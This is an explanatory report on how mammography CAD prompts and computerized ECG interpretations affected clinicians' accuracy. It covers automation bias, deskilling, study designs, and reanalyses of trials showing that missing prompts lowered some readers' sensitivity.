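# How mammography detection prompts and computer ECG readings affected clinicians' own accuracy

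## The two aids and how their effect on a reader is measured

Two computer aids were widely used in routine medical care long before deep learning, the neural-network technique behind most of today's diagnostic AI. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks areas of a mammogram, a set of X-ray images of the breasts, that may contain cancer. Electrocardiogram (ECG) software analyzes a recording of the heart's electrical activity and prints a diagnosis or description with the tracing. In both cases a clinician makes the final reading, so what happens to the patient depends on the software's accuracy, on how clinicians read with its output in front of them, and on whether years of reading that way change how well they read without it.

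### Marks on a mammogram

In breast screening a reader, usually a radiologist, looks at each woman's mammogram and decides whether to recall her for further tests. Few of the women have cancer. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reported 3,159 cancers across 625,625 American screening examinations, or about one in 200. A reader can miss a cancer by not noticing it, or by noticing it and judging it harmless. The designers of computer-aided detection (CAD) aimed to catch the cancers that readers don't notice.

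The software analyzes a digital version of the mammogram and marks areas worth examining, without giving a diagnosis. These marks are called prompts. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues describe the usual procedure in *Computer Aided Detection*. The reader first interprets the mammogram without prompts, then switches them on, checks whether they point to anything overlooked, and revises the original assessment if necessary. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) included this order in its approval of the first system, the ImageChecker M1000. FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* (1998) describes a device that draws the radiologist's attention to regions of interest only after the initial reading, to reduce "observational oversights". The device's label also warned readers not to dismiss a finding just because the software had not marked it.

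If readers searched and judged just as they would without prompts, following these rules would limit the harm from the software's misses. They would still recall any cancer they had found themselves, whatever the software marked. Prompts could only add recalls, some of them needless, and reading time. But Alberdi and colleagues suggest that expecting prompts may change how readers judge. A reader unsure about an ambiguous area may lean toward "no recall" at first, knowing that more information is coming. This would break none of the rules, and the reader might never notice the change.

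Most prompts are also false. The makers tuned CAD to mark nearly every cancer, and as a result it also marks many things that are not cancer. One evaluation of the ImageChecker found that it marked up to 90% of cancers, and another study counted an average of 2.06 prompts per case. Lehman and colleagues calculated that even if CAD improves sensitivity by 20%, the most optimistic published figure, a reader of 1,000 screening mammograms would find about one more cancer and would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks to find it. An unprompted cancer is one that the software failed to mark, even if it marked something else on the same mammogram.

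### A diagnosis on an ECG

The standard ECG uses ten electrodes on the skin to derive twelve electrical signals, or leads. According to *Recommendations for the standardization and interpretation of the electrocardiogram* (Kligfield, Gettes and colleagues, 2007), the machine filters out noise, picks out the heartbeats and builds a representative beat for each lead. It then locates the start and end of each wave, measures heights and intervals, and classifies the result. Some programs classify by fixed rules of the kind cardiologists use, such as checking whether a particular wave is taller than 1.5 millivolts. Others use statistical probabilities.

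The ECG program produces a computer statement, such as "sinus rhythm" (the heart's normal rhythm) or "inferior infarct" (damage from a heart attack in the lower wall of the heart). A CAD prompt only marks a place on the mammogram for the reader to check, whereas a computer statement is a proposed answer to the question the reader has to decide.

A computer ECG reading also reaches the clinician earlier than a mammography prompt does. GE Healthcare's *Marquette 12SL ECG Analysis Program Physician's Guide* (2019) reproduces the intended use that the manufacturer registered with the FDA, which is to provide "an initial automated interpretation" that the physician may confirm, edit or delete. The physician therefore usually starts with a page that already shows the software's answer. Hospitals can change this. ManualsLib's *MAC 5000 System*, the manual for one ECG machine, describes a setting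 for printing reports with or without the interpretation, and a label that marks a report as "Unconfirmed" until a physician has signed it off. Whether a different order or form of display changes the aid's effect has to be tested.

The order also affects what researchers can measure. A radiologist who follows the CAD procedure reads each mammogram before and after seeing the prompts, and a study can record both readings. An ordinary ECG record doesn't show what the physician would have concluded from the waveforms alone. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues, 2025) compared the software's initial reports with the physicians' final versions for 159,630 ECGs at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles. Physicians changed the text of 31.3% of the initial reports. The rate fell from 42.2% in 2011–12 to 18.4% in 2023,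 as newer versions of the program came into use.

That fall could have happened because the software improved or because physicians accepted its output more readily. Counting edits can't show which, because a harmless rewording counts as a change and a software error that the physician leaves uncorrected counts as agreement.

### How the aids spread

Computer reading of ECGs began in Washington, D.C. Hubert Pipberger started work at the Veterans Administration hospital there in 1957, and Cesar Caceres and a team at the National Institutes of Health followed in 1959, according to *Automated ECG Interpretation* (2021), a history of the field. Pipberger's program gave each possible diagnosis a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1. Caceres's team used conventional clinical criteria and processed one lead at a time. The first attempt was published in 1960.

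Around 1971 Glasgow Royal Infirmary introduced what its developers believed to be the first hospital minicomputer system for routine ECG interpretation. It needed one technician to run the tape recorder and another to watch the signal on an oscilloscope. According to the manufacturer, the program now sold by GE Healthcare appeared in 1980 and went into a bedside machine in 1982, where it produced an interpretation in under ten seconds. In 2007 Kligfield and colleagues wrote that many if not most American ECGs came from machines with interpretive software. Smulyan's *The Computerized ECG* (2018) put the US total at more than 100 million computer interpretations a year. The aid saved physicians reading time and was right about most normal tracings, but both Smulyan and Kligfield's group insisted that a trained physician review every computer interpretation.

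CAD came later than computer ECG readings and spread faster. The FDA approved the ImageChecker on June 26, 1998. CancerNetwork's *FDA approves ImageChecker computer system* reported that radiologists who had been finding about 80 of every 100 cancers were expected to find almost 88 with it. In 2001, readers still used CAD on fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms. In 2002, Medicare, the federal insurance program that mainly covers people over 65, increased its payment for CAD.

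Medicare billing records show that use of computer-aided detection (CAD) rose from about 2.26 million screening mammograms in 2004, or 39% of the Medicare total, to 4.31 million in 2008, or 74%, according to *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* (2010). Private offices used it on 81% of screening mammograms and hospitals on 70%. Lehman and colleagues found that by 2012, 83% of all screening mammograms in the registries they studied were digital images read with CAD. They put the cost of CAD at over $400 million a year and called the evidence that it improved accuracy sparse. The timing suggests that the payment mattered a good deal, although clinics were also moving from film to digital images in those years. Because buyers received a fee for each use, the wide adoption of CAD is poor evidence of its benefit.

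### Accuracy, automation bias and deskilling

Sensitivity is the share of cancers, or of other abnormalities, that readers detect. Specificity is the share of normal cases that they correctly judge normal. Researchers need both numbers, because a reader who recalled every woman for more tests would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. An aid that raises sensitivity may have made the reader better at telling abnormal cases from normal ones, or it may only have made the reader more willing to recall women.

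Both measures also depend on what counts as a cancer. Lehman and colleagues followed each woman for 12 months or until her next screening, whichever came first, and counted any breast cancer diagnosed in that time. A tumor diagnosed eight months after a negative reading therefore counted as missed, even if no one could have seen it on the mammogram.

Because cancer is rare in screening, most experiments use an enriched test set, a collection of cases with far more disease, or more errors by the aid, than ordinary practice contains. In one British experiment that Alberdi and colleagues reanalyzed, 60 of the 180 cases, or one in three, were cancers, compared with one in 200 in the American clinics. Enrichment lets 50 readers produce a usable result in a few sessions, but it also makes the average result depend partly on the mix of cases the experimenters chose.

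Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid when it is wrong. The term comes from work in the late 1990s on pilots in a flight simulator, which divided the resulting errors into omission and commission. In mammography, a reader makes an error of omission by failing to recall a woman because the software left her cancer unmarked, and an error of commission by recalling a woman for a harmless area that the software marked. ECG software normally prints some statement about the rhythm, so a condition it misses can appear as a false statement rather than a missing prompt. *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram* (Katoh, Yashima and colleagues, 2021) describes patients whose atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, went untreated for years because the software had called it "normal sinus rhythm". Although the software had missed the condition,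 the clinicians made an error of commission because they followed its false statement that the rhythm was normal.

Deskilling is the loss of an existing ability through reduced practice. Lisanne Bainbridge raised this concern in 1983, before either aid was widely adopted. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial control rooms, she argued that automation leaves operators to monitor the system and handle emergencies while taking away the hands-on practice those duties require. Readers of mammograms and ECGs still do more of the task themselves than those operators did, so her argument is only a hypothesis when applied to them.

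Automation bias and deskilling can both cause a clinician to miss something, and people often confuse them. A reader can develop automation bias on the first day with a new aid and recover fully once it is turned off. Deskilling takes time to develop and shows most clearly once the aid is gone.

### Three measurements

Separating the two effects requires measuring the same readers' accuracy at least three times: unaided before they adopt the aid (U0), with the aid's output in view (A), and unaided after they have used the aid for a long time (U1).

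The reliance effect is the difference between aided and unaided performance at the same stage of experience. At adoption it is A minus U0. In experienced users it is A minus U1, with A measured again because aided accuracy may also have changed. The skill effect is the change in unaided performance caused by using the aid over that period. It equals U1 minus U0, less any change that would have happened without it.

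A reader's aided and unaided scores can change differently over time. In an invented example, each score is the number of cancers found out of 100, and the reader's aided score stays the same for three years.

| Measurement | Condition | Cancers found (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| U0 | Unaided, before adoption | 80 |
| A | With the aid | 84 |
| U1 | Aid switched off after three years | 76 |

At adoption, the reliance effect is 84 minus 80, or four more cancers found. The aid helps while the reader uses it, and patients are better off than before it was introduced. But the reader's unaided score has fallen by four. If that score would have stayed the same without the aid, the skill effect is minus four, which is deskilling.

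After three years, the reader still finds 84 cancers with the aid but only 76 without it, so the reliance effect has doubled to eight. A hospital that tested its staff only at this point, by turning the software off for a week, would credit the aid with eight extra cancers found, although adopting it had gained only four. The eight does measure how many fewer cancers the hospital would find if the software failed now.

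The hard part of the calculation is estimating what would have changed anyway, because readers gain experience, grow older and move to new equipment with or without an aid. If similar readers who never used the aid improved from 80 to 82 over the same three years, the skill effect would be minus six, because the aided reader found four fewer cancers and also missed out on a gain of two. If the comparison group had instead fallen to 77, the skill effect would be minus one. Without such a group, we can't tell what caused the difference between U1 and U0.

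Few study designs provide all of this. Testing readers on the same cases with and without CAD measures a reliance effect, but if they already use CAD at work, their unaided score is closer to U1 than to U0. A sequential study compares a radiologist's readings of the same mammogram before and after the prompts appear, but the radiologist makes the "unaided" reading knowing that prompts will follow. Comparing a clinic's results before and after it buys the software approximates A minus U0, but the difference also includes the effects of anything else that changed in the meantime. None of these designs measures the skill effect unless researchers test readers without the aid before adoption and again years later, and also follow comparable readers who did not use it.

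### The net effect

An average reliance effect can conceal two opposite ones, since an aid may help on the cases it gets right and hurt on those it gets wrong. The two combine as follows:

Net effect = (share of cases the aid gets right × change in accuracy on those cases) + (share it gets wrong × change in accuracy on those cases)

The change in accuracy is aided minus unaided performance on the same cases at the same stage of experience, so the formula splits the reliance effect into its parts but does not measure changes in skill. It is a simple form of the calculation that Alberdi and colleagues recommend, a weighted sum over every combination of case type and reader type.

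CAD's net effect on sensitivity depends on the share of cancers it marks. In another invented example, CAD marks 90% of cancers, and readers using it find 3 percentage points more of the marked cancers but 20 points fewer of the unmarked ones. CAD then raises their overall sensitivity by 0.7 points (0.9 × 3 minus 0.1 × 20). If the same readers respond to CAD in the same way on an enriched test set where it has missed half of the cancers, it lowers their sensitivity by 8.5 points (0.5 × 3 minus 0.5 × 20). Specificity needs a separate calculation over normal cases, where CAD is right only if it places no prompts.

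Real error rates vary just as widely. Katoh and colleagues examined 50,000 consecutive ECGs from medical check-ups in Japan and judged the software's diagnosis inappropriate in 2.2%. Shah and Rubin (2007), in *Errors in the computerized electrocardiogram interpretation of cardiac rhythm*, checked 2,112 randomly selected ECGs against two experts and found the computer's rhythm wrong in 12%. It was right for 95.0% of tracings in sinus rhythm but only 53.5% of the others, which made up about a sixth of the sample. At those rates, the same software would be right about 74% of the time, rather than 88%, on a cardiac ward where half the patients had some other rhythm.

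Multiplying the changes in accuracy from a laboratory test by the shares from a clinic's records would give only a preliminary estimate in the view of Alberdi and colleagues, because the size of automation bias probably depends on how common the disease is in the cases being read. A reader who has seen cancer in every third case may react to a missing prompt differently from one who has not seen a cancer all week.

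## How a missing prompt makes a cancer easier to miss

CAD can miss a cancer by leaving the whole mammogram unmarked or by marking only harmless areas. The experiment that most directly tested how these failures affect readers originally had a different purpose.

### A test set full of CAD failures

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, wanted to estimate how often readers make mistakes when CAD is wrong. An earlier British trial with 50 readers had included too few cancers that CAD missed, so they assembled 60 new cases, half of them cancers, from the ImageChecker manufacturer's collection. CAD had failed on 20 of the 30 cancers, leaving nine mammograms unmarked and marking only the wrong area on eleven. Twenty readers from the earlier trial read the set once, with CAD.

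On average, the readers using CAD recalled 52% of the cancers in this set, compared with 76% for readers using CAD in the trial. Either the software's failures had misled them or the cases were unusually hard. To find out which, the researchers asked 19 other readers to read the same cases without CAD, and they recalled 68% of the cancers.

| Case, and what CAD had marked | Number of cases | Correct decisions with CAD | Correct decisions without CAD |
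|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, only the wrong area marked | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, mammogram blank | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| Normal, at least one mark | 12 | 92% | 87% |
| Normal, mammogram blank | 18 | 94% | 88% |

The unaided readers never saw CAD's output, so for them the rows only group the cases by what CAD had marked. The gap between readers with and without CAD was widest on cancers where CAD had marked nothing. At least 18 of the 20 readers with CAD passed seven of those nine cancers as normal. The gap was also statistically significant where CAD had marked only the wrong area, but not where it had marked the cancer correctly.

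Readers with CAD did better on normal cases, and the difference was significant for mammograms that CAD left blank. They recalled 6% of those women, compared with 12% for unaided readers. On blank mammograms, the recall rate with CAD was about half the unaided rate, whether or not the woman had cancer.

### How much of the gap came from the software

Some of the cancers may have been impossible to see. The researchers showed six senior readers from the unaided group where each cancer was and asked how hard it was to detect. Based on their answers, the researchers classed six cancers as probably invisible and repeated the analysis without them. Readers with CAD then recalled 61% of the remaining cancers and unaided readers 73%. On blank mammograms the figures were 33% and 54%, and where CAD had marked only the wrong area they were 55% and 67%. All three differences remained significant. But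 four of the six excluded cancers came from the blank group, leaving five cancers in that group. The statistical test allows for differences among readers, but it can't show whether five other blank mammograms would have given the same result.

The exclusion also removes cancers that readers may have recalled by luck, since a recall counts as correct even if the reader was worried about something else on the mammogram. Six unaided readers recalled one of the cancers that the senior readers considered nearly or completely undetectable, and four recalled another. No reader with CAD recalled either. *CAD in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2008), a later study of the 50-reader trial, found that about 13.5% of recalls for the less obvious cancers were based on a harmless area. Part of the original 25-point gap on blank mammograms may therefore reflect lucky recalls by the unaided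 readers.

A more serious weakness is that the researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the unaided group only after seeing the first result. Twelve of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without. The group with CAD also recalled fewer women in every row of the table, including women whose cancers CAD had marked correctly, where the prompts should have helped. Perhaps these readers were more cautious about recalling anyone.

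The nine-point gap on correctly marked cancers can be used as a rough correction for that. Subtracting it from the results without the invisible cancers leaves a loss of 12 points on mammograms CAD left unmarked and only 3 points on those where it had marked the wrong area. The correction is uncertain, since the nine-point gap could be due to chance, but it makes the evidence of harm much stronger for missing marks than for misplaced ones.

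The readers' expectations may also have played a part. All 20 readers with CAD had used it in the trial, where it missed roughly 30% of the cancers. This time it missed two-thirds. The researchers deliberately hid this from the readers by using the same number of cases, and roughly the same number of cancers, as in the earlier sets. Only ten readers returned the questionnaire afterwards. Four of them thought CAD had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its prompts more useful because fewer were distracting.

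In each of the trial's sets, only one or two of roughly ten blank mammograms contained a cancer. In the new set, 9 of 27 did. Readers who had learned to trust a blank mammogram could no longer rely on that rule, so the experiment measured the effect of something closer to an unannounced software fault than to the software's ordinary behavior. The high proportion of cancers is less of a problem for comparing the two groups, because both read the same cases.

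### The same readers with and without prompts

The 50 readers in the British trial read the same cases with and without CAD, so mismatched groups could not explain any difference. *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) reports that their sensitivity on the cancers CAD had missed was only about two percentage points lower with CAD, and that difference could have been chance.

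Whole-case results, though, include recalls made for the wrong reason. For the 2008 analysis, Alberdi and colleagues went back to 2,889 paper reports on 59 of the trial's cancer cases. They traced each mark a reader had drawn and compared its position with CAD's prompts and with an expert's record of where the cancer was. The 45 less obvious cases contained 82 features of cancer. CAD had correctly prompted 48 of them, given one the wrong type of prompt, and left the other 33 unmarked.

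With CAD, readers marked the correctly prompted features 1.6 percentage points more often than without it, and the remaining features 4.7 points less often. Both changes were significant, and they roughly cancelled out across all the features. Neither would have occurred if readers had ignored the prompts. The 4.7-point drop is in the same direction as the drop in the 2004 experiment but far smaller, as one would expect if much of the earlier gap came from the choice of cases and readers.

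An earlier American study, *Soft-copy mammographic readings with different computer-assisted detection cuing environments* (Zheng and colleagues, 2001), tested how less accurate prompts affect radiologists. Seven radiologists read 120 cases on a screen, once without prompts and once with each of four sets of prompts. Each set marked either 90% or 50% of the abnormalities and had an average of either 0.5 or 2 false prompts per image. The most accurate prompts improved the radiologists' performance significantly. As the prompts became less accurate, performance fell, and the radiologists missed more abnormalities in the areas without prompts. All seven showed the same trend.

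Poller, Zheng and colleagues (2002), in *Detecting abnormalities in noncued areas of digitized mammograms*, described one reader of the same material who ignored every prompted region and reported only abnormalities elsewhere. This reader found 76% of abnormalities when the screen showed no prompts, but between 43% and 60% of the unprompted ones when it did. Some of that drop may have occurred because the abnormalities that software fails to mark tend to be harder to find. But raising the number of false prompts from 0.5 to 2 per image also lowered the reader's sensitivity in the unprompted areas, and difficulty is less likely to explain that result.

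Stephen Taplin and colleagues in Seattle ran a larger test in 2006. Nineteen radiologists read 341 mammograms with and without CAD, in sessions six months apart. A third of the women stayed free of cancer for two years, a third developed it within one year, and the rest developed it in the second year. For cancers that appeared within a year, Patient Care Online's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer* reported a sensitivity of 82.7% without CAD and 83.1% with it when CAD had marked the lesion. When CAD had not marked the lesion, sensitivity for these cancers was 37.4% without CAD and 30.1% with it. The difference in CAD's effect between marked and unmarked lesions was statistically significant.

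These figures come from a trade report and don't quite fit together. The report gives an overall sensitivity of 63.2% unaided and 62% with CAD, a fall of 1.2 points. The separate figures for marked and unmarked cancers imply a fall of nearly 3 points for any mix of the two that averages 63.2% unaided. Those separate figures may cover only lesions that were visible on the mammogram, so their direction is more trustworthy than their exact size.

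Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008) did not see such results as a warning. In their study, *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, eight British readers worked through about 10,000 old screening mammograms, with cancers nearly as rare as in practice. The readers had trained with CAD for two months, partly to learn to dismiss false prompts. They recalled 82% of the women whose cancer CAD had correctly marked and 15% (29 women) of those whose cancer it had not. The researchers argued from these 29 recalls that missing prompts had not misled the readers.

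The 29 recalls show that these readers would overrule the software. But they did not read the cases unaided, so it is unknown how many more women they would have recalled without it. The low figure of 15% doesn't prove harm, because many of the unmarked cancers came to light years after the mammogram, and some may not have been visible on it.

### How many cancers CAD has to mark to break even

The net-effect formula can also show how many cancers CAD must mark for its gains and losses to balance. On the figures reported for Taplin's study, CAD adds 0.4 points of sensitivity on the cancers it marks and takes away 7.3 points on the rest. If p is the share of cancers it marks, it breaks even when:

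p × 0.4 = (1 − p) × 7.3

If the share p is below 7.3 ÷ 7.7, or about 95%, readers would miss more cancers with CAD than without it.

CAD marked fewer than 95% of cancers in two American practices. In a clinic study, *Screening mammograms* (2006), it marked 86 of 113 cancers, or 76%. The true rate was probably lower, because the 113 included only cancers that the radiologists or CAD had found. AuntMinnie's *Breast CAD put to the test in high-volume community practice* reported that CAD left 34 of 341 cancers unmarked in the other practice, a marking rate of 90%. With Taplin's figures, the formula gives a net loss of 1.4 points of sensitivity at the clinic's marking rate and 0.4 points at the community practice's. That would mean about 1.4 and 0.4 extra missed cancers per 100 women with cancer.

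The threshold is very sensitive to the small gain on marked cancers. If prompts had raised detection of those cancers by 2 points instead of 0.4, CAD would have needed to mark only 78% of cancers to break even. In the British trial, a gain of 1.6 points on marked cancers and a loss of 2.3 on unmarked ones put the threshold at about 59%. None of the experiments measured the gain precisely enough to show which threshold is right, so the 95% figure is better treated as a warning that CAD may have little room for error than as a standard it must meet.

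The gain is small partly because CAD, which was built to find overlooked cancers, mostly marks cancers that readers would have found anyway. Alberdi and colleagues showed in 2005 that unaided readers in the British trial were wrong in 14% of their decisions about cancers that CAD marked and 57% of those about cancers it missed. Readers also dismiss correct marks. Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiologists prove hasty in dismissing breast CAD* covered a University of Chicago study, presented in 2006, in which radiologists dismissed 70% of correct CAD marks, mistakenly judging the findings to be benign.

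### A shortened search or a changed judgment

A missing prompt could lead a reader to miss a cancer in two ways. The reader might stop searching too early, feeling that the software has covered the rest of the image, and never look at the abnormality. Or the reader might see it, hesitate, and decide that it must be harmless because CAD didn't mark it. Making readers search more thoroughly would help only with the first kind of miss.

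The halved recall rate on blank mammograms fits both accounts. A reader who searches less will find fewer harmless abnormalities as well as fewer cancers, and a reader who is reassured by the software will dismiss more of both.

Direct observation suggests that a missing prompt changes how readers judge what they see. For the 2005 paper, the researchers filmed readers at work, both in the trial and in everyday screening, and asked them to think aloud. Some readers treated the absence of a prompt as evidence against recalling the woman. Prompts also swayed decisions toward recall, and one reader said of a doubtful area that "without the prompt I'd probably let it go". The researchers found no evidence that readers paid less attention to mammograms without prompts. But this method was much better suited to catching reinterpretation than a shortened search, because someone thinking aloud can't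 mention a shadow they never noticed.

The paper report forms from the British trial weakly suggest the opposite. Readers with CAD were 4.7 points less likely to mark an unprompted cancer feature and 3.7 points less likely to rate it as suspicious. If they had still noticed these features but downgraded them, the suspicion ratings should have fallen further than the marks did. The instructions make this comparison less reliable, because readers had to mark only features that seemed to indicate cancer or need investigation. A feature that a reader saw and dismissed at once would not appear on the form.

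Eye tracking can show whether radiologists looked at an abnormality they missed. In *Small polyps at endoluminal CT colonography are often seen but ignored*, Plumb, Fanshawe and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 42 radiologists as they watched 30 videos made from scans of the colon, each containing a polyp. The radiologists often looked at the polyp but dismissed it. The second explanation requires that radiologists can miss something they have looked at, and this study shows that they can, but this result alone doesn't show that a missing prompt causes them to dismiss it.

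There is evidence that readers do search less of the image when they use newer software. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) tracked the gaze of 12 radiologists as they read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. The AI system gave suspicious regions a score from 1 to 100. When the radiologists used it, their gaze covered 9.5% of the breast area instead of 11.1%, and they spent 5.4 seconds looking at the cancers instead of 4.4. Their overall accuracy rose, but that average combines cancers that the AI scored highly with any that it missed, and the risk of a narrower search lies with the missed ones.

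*Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern in three radiologists reading chest X-rays. When a box correctly marked a lung nodule, the radiologists found it sooner and then covered more of the lungs. On 12 X-rays with a nodule but no box, one radiologist's accuracy was 67% without the CAD display and 17% with it. The other two did slightly better with it.

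The radiologist who did worse was also by far the fastest, spending about 5 seconds on a typical correctly marked image, while the others took 13 or 15. This radiologist seems to have cut the search short, but the evidence comes from one person and 12 images, and all three radiologists read the set first with boxes and then without them. The same radiologist covered the least lung when reading unaided, so the boxes may have exposed an existing habit.

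Both mechanisms probably operate, to different degrees in different readers. Distraction explains the effect of extra false prompts on Poller's single reader better than reassurance does, because that reader was deliberately searching the unprompted areas. A search that ended early is an equally poor explanation for the remarks that researchers overheard in the British screening rooms.

### When a missing prompt is good evidence

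Calling this automation bias suggests that the readers were careless. Alberdi and colleagues were reluctant to call it complacency, and argued in 2005 that treating a missing prompt as evidence against cancer could be rational. CAD put at least one prompt on most mammograms, so a prompt gave the reader little information, and a mammogram without prompts was rarer and more informative.

Suppose a clinic screens 20,000 women, of whom 100 have cancer. CAD places no prompts on 10 of the 100 cancer mammograms and on 36% of the normal ones, the share that Gilbert and colleagues found. About 7,170 women then have a blank mammogram, and roughly one in 720 of them has cancer. Among the women with at least one prompt, the figure is about one in 140. The starting risk was one in 200, so a prompt raises it by about 40%, while a blank mammogram cuts it by more than two-thirds. A reader who ignored the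 blank would therefore lose the stronger evidence. Taking blanks into account can also spare healthy women needless recalls, as the results on normal cases in the 2004 experiment suggest.

The weakness in this argument is its use of an average over all cancers. Readers turn to the software for faint or ambiguous areas rather than obvious tumors, and CAD is most likely to miss the cancers that readers also find difficult. If it left 36% of subtle cancers blank, the same share as for normal mammograms, a blank would give no information about whether a subtle cancer was present, yet it would reassure readers just as much as if it did. The harms are also unequal, since a needless recall leads to further tests, while a missed cancer may keep growing until the next screening.

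The manufacturer told readers to give a missing prompt no weight. Alberdi and colleagues doubted that readers could or should follow this instruction. They proposed giving readers a rule for how much weight to give a missing prompt. They also proposed occasionally adding invented cases with wrong CAD output to the normal workload, to remind readers what the software tends to miss. The rule would have to vary with the type of abnormality, because a weight that is right for the average cancer is too great for a subtle one.

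## Why prompts helped some readers and hindered others

The British trial with 50 readers, which supplied much of the evidence on missing prompts, found no average effect of CAD on accuracy. In *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts*, Taylor, Champness and colleagues (2005) recruited 30 radiologists, 15 radiographers trained to read mammograms and five other breast clinicians from five screening centers. British screening commonly uses two readers per mammogram, and one aim was to learn whether a less qualified reader with CAD could replace the second radiologist.

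Screening had found 40 of the trial's 60 cancers. The other 20 were found after a negative screening result, and an expert panel later judged that the original readers had missed them. The trial's readers read the mammograms with and without CAD in random order, at least a week apart, and saw the prompts on a paper printout.

Readers missed 24.7% of the cancers without CAD and 24.2% with it. They recalled 18.3% of the healthy women without CAD and 18.2% with it. Radiologists and radiographers did about equally well in both conditions.

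Alberdi and colleagues in 2005 compared each reader's decisions about the same cancer with and without CAD. The decisions differed in 422 of 2,988 pairs. In 220 of these, the reader recalled the cancer only with CAD, and in 202 only without it. Some of this is ordinary inconsistency, since readers change their minds between readings anyway. But when CAD had marked the cancer, 147 changes were for the better and 113 for the worse, while on the other cancers 73 were for the better and 89 for the worse. The difference between those ratios was narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.03). A second test, which compared whole cancers instead of single decisions, gave p = 0.045.

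### Scoring the readers and the cancers

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) examined whether CAD helped some readers and hindered others in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*. Taylor's team had earlier found no evidence that CAD affected able and less able readers differently. The 2013 analysis also accounted for how hard each cancer was to recognize.

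The difficulty of a cancer, in this analysis, is the share of readers who missed it without CAD. Eighteen of the 60 cancers had a difficulty of zero because all 50 readers recalled them, and the average was 0.24. A reader's ability is calculated from the same unaided readings:

Ability = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A reader who recalls 80% of the cancers and 20% of the healthy women has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.8, and so an ability of 0.6. A reader who recalls everyone scores zero, and one who recalls women at random scores zero on average, so readers can't raise their scores just by recalling more women. The 50 readers' abilities ranged from 0.37 to 0.76 and averaged 0.57.

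The researchers then fitted two logistic regression models, equations that estimate the probability of an event from other measurements. One model estimated the chance, p, that a reader of a given ability would recall a cancer of a given difficulty without CAD, and the other did the same with CAD. A stepwise procedure chose the terms. It began with a constant and added powers and products of difficulty (d) and ability (s) only where they improved the fit by more than a set penalty for complexity. It ended with these equations, in which d and s are on a log-odds scale:

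Without CAD: log(p / (1 − p)) = a₀ + a₁d + a₂d³ + a₃s² + a₄ds

With CAD: log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁d + b₂ds + b₃ds²

The products of d and s allow a reader's ability to affect the chance of recall more for some cancers than for others. CAD's impact is the chance of recall from the second equation minus the chance from the first.

The largest estimated gain was 8.7 percentage points, for a reader of slightly below average ability (0.51) and a cancer that 28% of readers missed. The largest estimated loss was 22.5 points, from 73.5% to 51.0%, for a reader with an ability of 0.758 and a cancer that half the readers missed. Only one of the 50 readers scored above 0.75, so the estimated loss depends heavily on that reader and on the shape of the fitted curve.

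The researchers checked the models against actual decisions by dividing the readers at an ability of 0.65 and the cancers at a difficulty of 0.5, then comparing recalls with and without CAD in each group.

| Readers | Cancers | Sensitivity without CAD | Change with CAD (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 less discriminating | 45 easier | 89.8% | +1.6 points (0.3 to 2.8) |
| 44 less discriminating | 15 difficult | 29.3% | not significant |
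| 6 most discriminating | 45 easier | 92.2% | not significant |
| 6 most discriminating | 15 difficult | 40.4% | −14.5 points (−25.7 to −3.4) |

The "not significant" entries come from Alberdi and colleagues, who describe an earlier version of the analysis in *Computer Aided Detection*. The 44 readers recalled easier cancers about 32 more times in 1,977 readings, and the six readers recalled difficult ones about 13 fewer times in 89. The net increase of about 19 recalls is close to the trial's overall surplus of 18, so the changes in the two remaining groups must have roughly cancelled out.

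If the figures are right, CAD's average effect depends on who is reading. With this mix of cancers, the 44 readers gained about 1.2 points of overall sensitivity, while the six more able readers lost about 3.6. CAD would have had no net effect on sensitivity in a group where a quarter of the readers were as able as those six, and would have lowered it in a group with a larger share of such readers. Radiologists and radiographers had similar results, so job titles would not have identified the more able readers.

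### How far to trust the loss

Povyakalo and colleagues called their analysis exploratory, and they chose the dividing lines only after seeing the models' results. They described 0.65 as a good "ad hoc" separator between readers whom CAD hindered and readers whom it helped. The table is based on the same decisions they had used to fit the models, so it shows that the equations describe this trial reasonably well, but not that the pattern would appear in another one. The 95% intervals also don't account for the choice of lines. The researchers found much the same pattern when they fitted other kinds of model, which makes it less likely to be a quirk of one equation, though every model would reproduce a pattern that arose by luck.

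The loss is also small in absolute terms. Thirteen missed recalls among six readers is about two each.

A subtler problem is regression to the mean. Any single test score reflects both skill and luck. The six highest scorers out of 50 will include some who were lucky that day, so their scores will tend to fall on another reading whether or not they use CAD. Randomizing the order of the readings doesn't prevent this, because the researchers picked the six using only the unaided reading.

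Povyakalo and colleagues replied that ability and sensitivity were not significantly correlated among the unaided readers (p = 0.08), so picking readers for high ability should not have favored those with inflated sensitivity. This is partly persuasive, because the six may have earned their high scores largely by correctly clearing healthy women, and luck on normal cases would not make their cancer detection fall later. But a p-value of 0.08 from 50 readers is weak evidence that the two measures are unrelated, especially when sensitivity is part of the formula for ability.

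In the table, the six recalled 40.4% of the difficult cancers without CAD, against 30.6% for all 50 readers. If that whole advantage was luck, they would have fallen back by about 10 points on a second reading even if CAD had no effect, which is two-thirds of the reported loss. Some of the advantage was probably real, so 10 points is an upper limit, but a chance fall of only 3.4 points, or three readings out of 89, would be enough for the 95% interval to include zero.

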